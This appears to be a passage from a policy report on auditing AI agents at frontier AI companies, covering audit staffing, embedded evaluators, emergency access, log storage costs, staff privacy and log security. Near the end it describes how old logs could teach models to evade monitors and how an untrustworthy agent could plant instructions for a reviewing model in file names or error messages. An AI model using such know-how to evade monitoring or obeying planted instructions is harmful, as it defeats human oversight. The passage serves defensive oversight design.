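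*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around the model, and of the company's decision-making. The audit trail belongs mostly with the systems. An auditor could pick 50 changes to the training code and look for a matching approval for each, or start a test agent and check whether it gets a monitor. Auditing only policies and committees would not catch a missing approval or monitor. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company breached in 2017, which had risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed the known vulnerabilities that the attackers used.

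A company can staff the audit function in three ways. Its own employees know the systems and keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company, which must also give outsiders access to more sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists for particular jobs and controls what each of them sees. They also advise a waiting period before people from a technical or safety team audit controls they helped design.

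The usual yearly audit alone is too slow for this work, since the company may replace its models and monitors several times between audits. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits adequate for stable matters such as who may approve what. They suggest a quick review of six to eight weeks for an unexpected problem, and continuous automated checks for some controls. Comparing approvals with code changes suits continuous checking because a program can do it for every change, though someone still has to check the program.

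Zhao's method gives auditors a precise way to report the result. "People approve all changes to training code" is too vague to test. The company could instead claim that every change an agent made to the training code in March had prior approval, for that exact version, from someone other than the sponsor. One confirmed exception contradicts this claim. To support it, the auditor needs an independent list of all the changes and an approval for each. If the company has lost a day of approval records, the auditor should report that nobody can determine whether the claim is true, and name the missing records. This is more honest than reporting a pass, and the company learns what to repair.

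Internal auditors can escape pressure from the training team, but not from the company. Embedded evaluators are better placed to resist company pressure if their terms are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms are considerably stronger than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood in the summer.

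Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and receive reasons whenever the company refuses them information. Serious unresolved problems should go to the board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support the argument.

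### Emergency access

Suppose that at two in the morning a training run is about to destroy weeks of work, and the code's owner doesn't answer the phone. If the controls allow no quick access, employees will find a way around them and leave no record. The company should provide an emergency procedure, as nuclear plants do for suspending a security measure. The engineer on call and a security officer could jointly open access for one hour. The system would record everything done in that time and alert the audit team at once. Somebody who took no part would review every use within two working days, even if nothing went wrong.

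The company reviews every emergency grant because, if it reviewed only those that looked odd, an insider would need only a plausible crisis to avoid review. At the end of each month, it can check that the number of emergency grants from the authorisation server equals the number of reviews completed or still within the deadline. A high number of grants, such as forty a month, would suggest that ordinary approval is too slow for the work, just as false entries at nuclear plants sometimes reflected an impossible schedule.

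### What the records cost and whom they expose

Storage is the easiest problem to solve. If each of the 10 million sessions produced two megabytes, the transcripts would take up 20 terabytes. In Dai and colleagues' tests, an independent ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it was used to check, and the version they stored took up 2.78 times as much space as those records. Transcripts and ledger together would therefore take up between 42 and 76 terabytes, which would cost about $800 to $1,500 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Long sessions could multiply that cost by ten or more, but it would still be small for a company that trains advanced models.

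The log slows the agent very little. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 millionths of a second per recorded event, or about a twentieth of a second in a job of 1,000 actions. Most of the expense comes from analyzing the log. The company can reduce it by running a cheap check first, as Anthropic did, except for highly sensitive work such as changes to training code.

Staff privacy is harder, because a full transcript contains whatever an employee typed, which might include a complaint about a manager or a question about an illness. One remedy is a gatekeeper like the one in aviation. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that, when the company designs the format, it decide what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it. The company should also tell employees that it won't use the records to measure their productivity, and should log each search so that an auditor can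 check how the records are used.

Removing a record from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. To allow deletion, the company can chain a hash of each record's content and store the content elsewhere, so that deleting the content leaves the chain intact. Cowper (2026) describes a draft standard in which a "tombstone" replaces a deleted record and preserves its number, its time and its links to other records. Someone could use a tombstone to hide evidence, so two people should approve each one and record the reason, and nobody should be able to create one for a job under investigation.

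The log also contains trade secrets, such as how the company selects examples for its next model. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that a company can let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. This works while the company cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it. The scheme also lets the company choose which events the auditor sees, so the auditor needs the right to pick them from a complete list.

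For broader access, Charnock and colleagues suggest company devices, secure rooms and checks on what evaluators take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, noting that some US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. These limits might make an evaluator less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can resign and start there the next week.

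The log may become the most attractive target in the company because it holds source code, research plans and possibly passwords that appeared in a command, all in one place. It also shows which behaviour sets off the monitors and which doesn't, so the company should keep old logs out of its training data, where models could learn from them how to evade the monitors.

Several precautions reduce the danger. Software can remove passwords before it stores a record, and short-lived credentials make any that slip through less useful. Agents should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. The log needs its own administrators and accounts, so that someone who takes over the training system doesn't also control the log. The encryption keys should be stored apart from the records. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, all the keys derive from one master secret, so a thief who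 obtained that secret and the records could read the entire log.

The models that examine the log need protection too, because they read text that an untrustworthy agent may have written. An agent could leave instructions for the reviewing model in a file name or an error message. The reviewing model should therefore not be able to close a serious case, delete a record or change a permission. If an entry misleads it, the damage is then limited to one missed alert, and a person can still find the evidence later.
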